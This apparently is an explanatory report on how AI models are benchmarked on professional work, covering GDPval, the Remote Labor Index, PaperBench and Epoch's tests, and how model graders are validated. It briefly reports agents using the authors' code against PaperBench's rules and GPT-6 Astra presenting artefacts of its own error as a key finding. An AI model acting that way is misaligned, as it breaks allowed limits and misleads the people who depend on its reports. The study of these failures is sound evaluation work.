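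To see how much the full instructions matter, OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It is less clear how unrealistic the original instructions were. Graders rated the instructions for 89% of the public tasks as about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But a professional can usually ask when something is unclear, and part of the job may be to persuade the client to want something else.

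Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object in *GDPx* that GDPval's tasks are out of date. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI and computing, and the article introduces the firm's own rival benchmark. They consider GDPval inadequate for current models because it was designed when "agents weren't really even a thing yet", but they add that it is still the most popular general benchmark in announcements of new models.

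The remark about agents is an exaggeration, as OpenAI gave its models web search and a tool for running code at launch. But the criticism of the tasks is largely right. Producing a single file from complete instructions and at most one reference file is a small test for a system that can work for hours across many documents. GDPval-AA gives models better tools and more turns, but the tasks are the same. Artificial Analysis has dropped GDPval-AA from its overall index of model ability, which now includes simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files.

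The objection does not affect the method, because experts could compare deliverables from much larger projects in the same way. It also does not undermine the finding that models improved greatly on these tasks between 2025 and 2026. GDPval-AA still separates strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 136 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier, which gives the newer model an expected score of 69% against the older one.

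SemiAnalysis also objects to the choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that the best models are too expensive to be worth using in many jobs, so a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where AI will have the most impact. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict AI companies' revenue, but property managers and order clerks belong in a test of how much ordinary office work models can do.

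## Judging whether a client would accept the work: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and small video games. GDPval's graders instead choose the better of two deliverables, and the one that loses may still be usable. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that the best agent at that time did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

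### Buying finished projects

Scale AI considers freelance projects a good test of what agents can do alone, because each one is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, where they had completed an average of 89 jobs each. The researchers paid about $41 per project for copies of work the freelancers had already done. For each project, the freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished deliverable, and reported how long the work had taken and what it had earned. The researchers checked 550 of these projects, added a few dozen from other sources, and kept 240.

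The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production, architecture and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was $633, with the most expensive project costing $22,500. The average working time is close to the average for 275 jobs done by a random sample of Upwork freelancers.

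In one brief, the client asks for five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models. The client supplies pictures of the earbuds and their case, and wants the animations to show features such as the soft tips and the replaceable battery.

The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, and files that graders could not open in a web browser. They also left out most legal work because of privacy concerns, and content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. The index therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do. In 2025, leaving out content writing and related categories would by itself have made such an estimate too low.

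### The grader's question

A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and the professional's deliverable, and then examines the AI's version. There are three possible ratings:

1. The AI's work falls short of the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

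The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive the second or third rating. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria, but found that a deliverable could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

The ratings combine two questions, whether the work is acceptable and whether it is as good as the professional's. Work that is acceptable but slightly worse than the professional's does not clearly fit any of the three ratings. Training partly addresses this, because graders learn to think as a client would and to forgive the AI any minor omission that the professional also made. But borderline cases should become more common as models improve, and the score will then depend more on how graders handle them.

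The Remote Labor Index's graders know which deliverable is the AI's, unlike GDPval's. They are also trained on faults common in AI work, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real problems quickly, but a grader who expects bad work from an AI might reject something they would have accepted from a person.

Graders had a suggested limit of 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Twenty minutes was enough in 2025, when many deliverables had glaring errors, but it may not be enough to find a subtle mistake in a set of architectural drawings. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as the work improved.

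### Three votes per project

Three people grade each project independently, and the majority decides. Suppose each grader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If three graders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to 97.2%. Voting leaves accuracy at 90% if all three make the same mistakes, perhaps because none of them opens the 3D model behind an attractive picture. The index's graders are probably somewhere in between, since they work separately but have watched the same training videos and compare the AI's work with the same reference.

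Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the deliverables were bad, so graders could agree about that often just by rejecting almost everything. Two graders who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2% of the time.

The researchers' own checks are more informative. They reviewed every deliverable that the graders had accepted. This mattered because the score was so low that even rare errors could have produced most of the apparent successes. If an agent really succeeds on six of 240 projects, and a majority of graders wrongly accepts 2.8% of the other 234, false successes will outnumber real ones.

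Two of the researchers also checked deliverables from 50 random projects for work that the graders had wrongly rejected, and found none. The best agent's true success rate in October 2025 was certainly low, but this sample was too small to rule out a rate of 5% rather than the measured 2.5%. If 2.5% of the rejected deliverables had been acceptable, the true rate would have been about 5%, and a sample of 50 would still have had a 28% chance of containing none of them.

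### Why the work failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written explanations from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A deliverable could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, or a house that looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant watching a video, inspecting a building plan or playing a game.

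The few successes mostly involved sound, single images, text or code. Manus, the best of the 2025 agents, made two acceptable Halloween advertisements from a client's recipe photos. Other agents separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment or built interactive charts for a web page.

Later models' mistakes were less obvious. In one project, the client wants an existing engagement ring redesigned around a stone with a different cut. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wants a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, and a grader would have had to open its 3D model of the room to see that the model was malformed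 and had no surface textures.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows the main published results. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
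| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Chance cannot explain the rise, because the margin of error for Fable 5.2 is about six percentage points and Manus's true rate was very unlikely to be above about 5%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, however, is only one project and could be due to chance.

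The projects appear to have stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues published ten of them and planned to calculate scores from the 230 they kept private, but the reported percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, which suggests that the scores include the public ten. A newer model could have seen those ten in training. Even if Fable 5.2 passed all ten for that reason, it would still have passed 89 of the 230 private projects, or 38.7%.

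The first figure for Fable 5, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported as 16.1% in early July, was provisional. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the remaining 22. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it passed three of them.

Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, ran the human grading for the July results, again by comparing the AI agents' work with the professional's deliverable. But the conditions for the agents had changed a great deal. In 2025 they had at most $30 to spend on each project, and those using Scale's own computer environment had a default limit of one hour. In July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50 per project,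 or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this review step improved the results, but compared the new models with the older ones' original scores. Some of the increase between October and July therefore comes from the better set-up, and calculating how much would require running the old models again.

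It is less clear who carried out the November tests. Anthropic announced the new model on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and published the scores on a product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. That page does not say who ran or graded the tests, and refers readers to the model's system card for the method. The scores are consistent with testing on all 240 projects, most of which are private, so the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI was probably involved. Independent grading would matter because the scores depend on the graders' judgement and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them.

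Comparisons within Anthropic's table are more trustworthy than those between July and November. In that table, Fable 5.2 passed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic evaluated both models the same way, most of that difference must come from the model.

### Gradual improvement under a pass-or-fail rule

A model's score can double without its work becoming twice as good, because a client may reject a whole project over one bad part. The bathroom client asks for three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and separate plans for the lighting, toilet, electrics and floors. In a simplified case, every project has ten parts, all ten must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

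| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of an acceptable project |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 83% | 15.5% |
| 91.5% | 41.1% |

Improving from 70% to 83% of the parts right adds about 13 points to the automation rate, while the smaller improvement from 83% to 91.5% adds about 26. On these assumptions, Fable 5.1's score of 17.9% would correspond to getting 84% of the parts right, so a fairly modest improvement could have produced the jump to Fable 5.2. Real projects are not this regular, but most need several things to go right at once.

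Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the problem and also had graders judge which of two agents' deliverables was closer to acceptable. They turned these judgments into Elo ratings, with the human professionals at 1,000. Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which gives Manus an expected score of 64% against Gemini. Both agents had failed at least 97% of the projects, but the ratings showed a clear difference in the quality of their work.

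A threshold is still the right measure for a client who wants to hand over the whole job, since they can't use a nearly finished ring design. But a jewellery designer might save hours by starting from Fable 5's design and correcting the prongs. The automation rate doesn't count this kind of help, so a low score is weak evidence that AI is useless to freelancers.

### Prices and the rest of a freelancer's job

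The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $22,500 project equally. Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the projects that each agent completed. Manus completed six cheap projects, so it earned only $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, which is 1.2% by value compared with 2.5% by number. The two measures can also rank agents differently. GPT-5 completed four projects and Grok 4 completed five, but GPT-5's were worth more in total.

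Weighting by price would be better for estimating how much freelance income is at risk, but it makes the score unstable because the most expensive project alone accounts for 16% of the total value. The freelancers also supplied the prices themselves, and some are estimates of what the work would cost. The two measures may have moved closer together since 2025, because in the July tests longer projects, which tend to be more expensive, were no less likely to succeed than shorter ones.

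AI attempts cost an average of $2.34 in 2025, which was negligible next to the professionals' prices. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit on every project in July, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's price of $633. The actual cost was lower, since the Center for AI Safety chose the limit so that few projects would reach it. But a client would also need a way to recognise the failures without a professional's version to compare them with.

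Besides completing projects, freelancers find clients, work out what they want and revise the work after seeing their reaction. In the index, the brief is complete before the agent starts, because the researchers asked the freelancers for anything missing, and the 2025 instructions told agents not to ask questions. The complete brief makes the projects easier than real commissions, but the lack of feedback makes them harder, since a real client who disliked the ring's prongs would probably ask for new ones before rejecting the design.

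The Center for AI Safety overstates the case when it writes that the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing", given the changes in the set-up and the number of categories left out. The index shows that AI agents can now complete many well-specified projects, often in design and media, that they could not complete a year earlier. This does not mean they can replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

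## Grading against a written rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a deliverable. The grader answers many small questions, such as whether the figures are correct and whether the chart is readable, and a formula combines the answers into a score. Epoch AI used rubrics to test models on its own work, whereas graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give one overall verdict on each deliverable.

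### Weights and trees

Each criterion has a weight, which reflects its importance, and the grader gives it a mark, usually 1 if the deliverable meets it and 0 if not. The score is the weighted average of the marks:

score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose someone commissions a short report on how much electricity data centres use. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to correct figures, 2 to proper sources, 2 to a readable chart and 1 to keeping within the length limit. A report that meets every criterion except correct figures scores (2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 50%.

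A grader may still hesitate over "correct figures" when most but not all of the figures are right. The designer can split this criterion into the national total (weight 2), the growth rate (weight 1) and the forecast for 2030 (weight 1), which turns the rubric into a tree. The grader marks only the criteria at the ends of the branches, called leaves, and the score of each higher criterion is the weighted average of those directly below it. If only the forecast is wrong, the figures score (2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 75%, and the whole report scores (5 × 0.75 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 87.5%.

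The wrong forecast lowers the score by 12.5 points because it is a quarter of a branch that counts for half the total. Splitting a branch into more leaves makes the marking finer but does not increase the branch's weight. The weights remain a matter of judgement. If the four original criteria had counted equally, the report with the wrong figures would have scored 75% instead of 50%.

### PaperBench: 8,316 criteria for 20 papers

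OpenAI built very large rubric trees for PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning research (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The agent receives a paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, along with clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write all the code from scratch and supply a script that runs the experiments. OpenAI then runs that script on a fresh machine, so that the grader can tell newly generated results from numbers the agent copied. The agent may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. OpenAI found ten violations of this rule in 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero.

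All 20 papers had earned a featured presentation at the conference. OpenAI left out purely theoretical papers and those that required several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. It then asked 42 authors for help, and 20 agreed. The benchmark therefore covers good experimental research that can run on a single machine and excludes much of a large AI laboratory's work.

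Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors checked it, often over several rounds. This took weeks per paper. The engineers kept splitting criteria until an expert who knew the paper could check each of the lowest-level ones, called leaves, in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves.

One of the papers introduces a method for reinforcement learning. The top level of its rubric tree requires the agent to have reproduced the paper. One branch below that covers the methods, a smaller branch within it covers the structure of the model, and a still smaller one covers a component called the encoder. One leaf on that last branch requires the encoder to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort the result into one of 32 bins. A grader can check this by reading a few lines of code, without judging the replication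 as a whole.

There are three kinds of leaf. The last column of the table adds up the counts for the 20 papers.

| Kind of leaf | What the grader checks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code for a step looks correct | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script actually ran the step | 4,076 |
| Result match | The new results agree with the paper's finding | 566 |

Only result leaves show that a finding has held up. For one paper, for instance, the results must show that removing one part of a forecasting method makes its predictions worse in every set-up. Replication means matching the results, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of leaf to give an agent partial credit for correct code that it never ran, or for an experiment that ran but came out differently.

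### Early scores and a human comparison

OpenAI tested six models in April 2025, with three attempts per paper and a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and none of the other four scored above 6.0%. Every model except Claude often stopped early, either treating the work as finished or meeting a problem it could not solve. OpenAI then tried a scaffold that removed the option of stopping and told the agent to take one step at a time. This reversed the order of the top two, with o1 scoring 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the scores don't show what current agents can do.

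For comparison, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. They worked part-time on four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. After a week, OpenAI kept only the best attempt at each paper and let that person continue for up to three more weeks. On the three papers where the attempt reached 48 hours of work, the average score was 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly while the people were still reading. But it hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours.

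The comparison somewhat favours the people because it sets the best of three human attempts against o1's average. They could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so 41.4% measures what a skilled person could do with the AI tools of the time. These advantages less easily explain why the two curves have different shapes. Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 was good at producing code and bad at working out how to improve it.

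The human result also shows how hard it would be to score 100%. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the papers' original code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy, and it lacks the script that PaperBench requires. A score of 40% may therefore be respectable, which readers could not tell without the human comparison.

### Epoch's test of its own work

Epoch AI defined 100% in advance as the standard it expects of its own staff. The project began without a rubric. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes how researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch's work and asked whether he would use each result. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the page's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data, but after two rounds of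 feedback totaling about forty comments, Ho still preferred to start from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article to the newsletter platform Substack but invented the footnotes.

Ho used real tasks and asked the question that matters to an employer. But the model failed all three tasks, and a much better model might have too. Nobody else could have repeated the test, because the standard was one person's willingness to use the work.

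In October 2026 Epoch published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from these areas. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task without human help, and Epoch graded the work by hand.

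Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%. This means that their output met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). At 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the task. It had already dropped one basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

Hong reported a second round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the lower contractor standard when they analysed a data centre.

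The two leading models are 17 points apart, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Averages over a small set of tasks are unreliable. With 11 equally weighted tasks, an extra 33 points on one of them raises the average by three. But a 17-point lead requires 187 extra points across the 11 tasks, more than one lucky attempt could add. Fable 5.2 was probably better at this kind of work, in ways the index does not measure.

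### Where the models lost marks

Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, although those with downloadable weights struggled even there. Models did worse when the task called for broader judgement, most clearly in the research tasks. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In November, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

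In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment testing several AI models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these blank answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have noticed them, raised the budget and started again.

The design mistake was small and easy to fix. The misinterpretation was more serious because it presented the effect of that mistake as a fact about the world, and someone who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

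In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It put so much information in the chart that the point was no longer clear. Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a clean and simple chart. Nobody had written down a rule about how much information is too much, and the model did not infer one from the examples.

### Why 65% can be a failed task

A rubric for the pilot experiment might have ten equally weighted criteria, such as whether the code runs, the right models are tested, the results are saved, and the charts have labels. GPT-6 Astra's work might have met eight of them and scored 80% despite reaching a false conclusion. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the October deliverables if an employee had submitted them.

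An average can hide this because success on one criterion makes up for failure on another. In the simplified ten-part project from the discussion of the Remote Labor Index, a model with a 90% chance of getting each part right would average 90%, but only about 35% of its deliverables (0.9¹⁰) would have every part right.

Real criteria are not independent, and the average score barely constrains the pass rate. A model that meets every criterion on nine tasks and none on the tenth has an average of 90% and a pass rate of 90%. If it instead misses one criterion in ten on every task, the average is still 90% but the pass rate is zero. Epoch's November results resemble the second case, in that the best model averaged 82% and no task reached the employee standard. The difference matters to an employer because in the second case somebody has to check and repair every deliverable.

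Marking some rubric items as essential, and failing any deliverable that misses one, stops a model from making up for a false conclusion with tidy files. For the pilot experiment, the essential items would include a budget that lets the models answer and a conclusion that the data support. A deliverable with a missing axis label would lose only a few points. This is closer to how a manager judges work.

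Pass-or-fail scoring can hide differences between models. It would have given all six of Epoch's models a zero in November, hiding Fable 5.2's lead. It also becomes too strict if a long rubric treats every item as essential. PaperBench has an average of 416 individually graded requirements per paper, and an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would meet them all in only 1.5% of its attempts. A designer must therefore decide which few items are essential before seeing how models fail. It also makes sense to publish the average score alongside the pass rate, so that progress remains visible.

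Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% does not mean models are 65% of the way to automation, in either time or difficulty. Models are likely to meet the easy criteria first, and the last third may take longer than the first two thirds. The score also does not mean that the model saves an employee 65% of the work, because the employee has to find the mistakes before fixing them.

### Credit for the easy parts

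PaperBench gives a rough measure of how much easy items can raise a score. OpenAI released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the grader marks only the code-development leaves and nobody runs the code. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Writing code that looks right was evidently much easier than using it to produce the paper's results. On the full benchmark, agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although OpenAI allowed 12 hours. This suggests that many agents had not set up most of the experiments they were supposed to run, though some experiments are quick.

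PaperBench weights rubric items by importance rather than difficulty. That is the right choice for a benchmark meant to measure useful work, because a task's difficulty doesn't make its result more useful. But it means the weights don't prevent a model from earning a good deal of credit before it can replicate a paper.

Code-Dev is popular partly because the full benchmark is expensive to run. Starace and colleagues estimated that one run of o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, before grading. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of Code-Dev and stops its agents after an hour. Such a test can compare two ways of writing research code, but its scores do not measure how often agents replicate papers. Scores for o1 on Code-Dev and the full benchmark were only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.48.

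### What the rubric's authors did not foresee

A grader can give or withhold credit only for what is in the rubric. Someone writing criteria for a pilot experiment may well ask whether the model ran enough trials, but not whether it gave the models it was testing enough tokens to answer. A broader criterion, such as "the conclusions follow from the data", would cover that mistake, but the grader would then have to work out what the data show, and the rubric was supposed to break up large judgements of that kind. The Remote Labor Index reports a similar problem, that work could satisfy a detailed list of criteria and still look unprofessional.

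Very specific criteria carry the opposite risk of penalizing a good solution because it differs from the one the designer had in mind, much as correct code failed SWE-bench tests that required a particular function name. PaperBench is less exposed to this than most benchmarks, because agents must follow a published method and one of the method's inventors has said which details matter. Requiring 32 bins is reasonable if the paper used 32 bins, but it would be a poor criterion for testing whether an agent can invent a good method of its own.

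Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid, and that they cannot rule out loopholes. They hide the rubric from the agent so that it cannot tailor its work to the criteria. The agent has to infer from the paper what is worth reproducing, which is fair in a test of replication. Hiding the criteria is harder to defend when they are matters of house style, because a new employee could ask about them.

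Taste matters more in Epoch's tests than in PaperBench. Another publisher might have liked some of the extra information in Fable 5.1's crowded chart, or have been willing to publish the short reports after a light edit. Epoch chose the tasks from its own staff's jobs, set the standard and did the grading. This doesn't make its verdicts wrong, and the token-budget error would be an error anywhere. But the percentages depend on how demanding Epoch is, so they don't apply to other employers. Its researchers concluded only that current models cannot replace workers, "at least not at Epoch". In February, Ho had suggested that people in other fields run similar tests on their own jobs. Tests at a law firm and an architect's office, for example, would help show which of the models' weaknesses are general.

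### Why use a rubric at all

Most of these weaknesses are also present when a grader gives a single overall verdict. An expert who prefers one chart to another is also relying on taste, and may overlook an error that nobody mentioned. But a rubric puts many of these choices in writing. OpenAI has published PaperBench's rubrics, so a reader who thinks the execution leaves count for too much can change the weights and recalculate the scores, which nobody could do with Ho's decision to rewrite an article.

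A rubric also shows where the work went wrong. Two agents may both score 20% on PaperBench, one because its code is faulty and the other because it wrote good code but never ran it. The first needs to write better code, while a different scaffold might be enough to help the second. GDPval's graders explain their rankings, but someone has to read and sort the explanations to find such patterns.

Narrow questions should also be easier to grade consistently. Two experts might disagree about whether an agent has replicated a paper, but quickly agree that it sorted the rewards into 32 bins. They can still disagree about the rubric's weights, but those weights stay the same for every model. An evaluator can apply the same rubric to a new model a year later without asking a professional to produce new work for comparison.

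The main obstacle to grading against a rubric is labour. In OpenAI's early trials, an expert took tens of hours to mark a single PaperBench attempt by hand. The launch tests covered six models, with three attempts at each of 20 papers, or 360 attempts in total. At 20 hours each, marking them would have taken 7,200 hours, more than three years of full-time work. OpenAI gave the job to another AI model instead. Epoch had only 66 deliverables to grade in October and could do it by hand.

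## Using AI models as graders

A model grader is an AI model that scores another model's work. Researchers often call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Its main advantage is that it costs less than expert grading. Starace and colleagues estimate that their model grader for PaperBench, OpenAI's benchmark of replicating research papers, costs about $66 per attempt, whereas an expert needs tens of hours. At that price, grading the 360 attempts in OpenAI's main experiment would cost about $24,000. Each expert comparison in GDPval takes more than an hour, and OpenAI used 1,980 per model, roughly a year of full-time work.

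Like a unit test, a model grader is fast, but it is less repeatable because it may give the same work different marks on different runs. RAND, an American research institute, adds that model graders are biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields.

### From prompt to verdict

PaperBench's grader marks one criterion at a time. Its prompt contains the research paper, the whole rubric, that criterion and files from the agent's attempt. Many attempts are too long to include in full, so the model first ranks the files by relevance and the prompt includes only the top ten. For a criterion about code, the prompt includes the source code. For a criterion about results, it includes the script, its log and the output files, but not the source code. For some papers, OpenAI also supplies reference notes that the agent did not have. The grader then decides whether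 the attempt meets the criterion.

Each paper has an average of 416 criteria, and grading them all takes about 50 million input tokens, or 120,000 per criterion. Each verdict costs about 16 cents.

GDPval's automatic grader compares two deliverables without a rubric. For its tests of scientific knowledge and planning, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has experts write grading guidance, and a panel of models applies it.

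Whatever the arrangement, the evaluator has to validate the grader by having people grade a sample of the same work and comparing the verdicts.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders each review 100 deliverables. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%, which sounds good. But each grader accepts 70% of the deliverables, so they would often agree even if they decided at random:

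chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the work is good or nearly all is bad. The Remote Labor Index's graders agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but if each of them accepted 3% of the deliverables, their kappa would be about 0.04.

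Narrow questions can produce much better agreement. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from two different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, for 93% agreement and a kappa of about 0.85. This task is much easier than judging whether either reviewer was right.

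### GDPval: when the experts disagree

OpenAI built GDPval's automatic grader from GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with those of the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one grader records a win and the other a tie, their agreement is 0.5. The researchers did not use kappa because its usual forms are less suited to verdicts that include ties.

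The automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap is larger than it looks because chance agreement is high. Two graders who gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as each other, would agree at least 50% of the time. Experts therefore agreed with each other at most 21 points more often than they would by chance, and the automatic grader's shortfall is at least about a quarter of that margin.

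Disagreement among experts also limits how good any grader can appear. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that experts make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability a, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708, so a ≈ 0.82

A perfect grader would then agree with an expert only 82% of the time, because the expert is wrong in the other 18% of cases. On the same assumptions, GDPval's automatic grader is right about 74% of the time. A grader that agreed with individual experts more than 82% of the time would be repeating some of their mistakes.

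Using the majority verdict of three experts would raise the limit to about 92%, but would triple the cost of validation. A majority verdict would help less when the experts have different tastes. If half of a profession prefers a short memo and half a thorough one, there may be no right answer.

Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose deliverables are easy to tell from a professional's. The automatic grader agreed with experts less on work from OpenAI's stronger models, where it would be most useful. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from automatic grading because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and had trouble with sounds other than speech. They still recommend expert comparison for GDPval.

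### PaperBench: checking is easier than doing

To validate PaperBench's grader, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated their own grades as correct. The table shows how closely several models matched those grades. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's passes that were correct) and recall (the share of correct passes that the model gave). A perfect grader scores 1.

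| Model used as grader | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini as the grader because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at a twelfth of the cost. o3-mini scored only 2.6% when it tried to replicate the papers itself. A model can evidently be a reasonable grader of work it could not do, at least when somebody has broken the grading into hundreds of narrow questions.

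An accuracy of 83% means the grader marks about one criterion in six wrongly. Random errors largely cancel out when hundreds of marks go into one score, but a consistent tendency to be generous or harsh does not. OpenAI's validation set consisted of replications written from scratch or adapted from the papers' original code, and the AI agents' attempts that the grader has to mark may contain different mistakes. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is less accurate than an expert, and suggest that future work test such graders on submissions designed to fool them.

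### Order, length and style

Some of a model grader's errors come from features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists studies showing that model graders are influenced by an answer's length, its position in the comparison, and whether they wrote it themselves.

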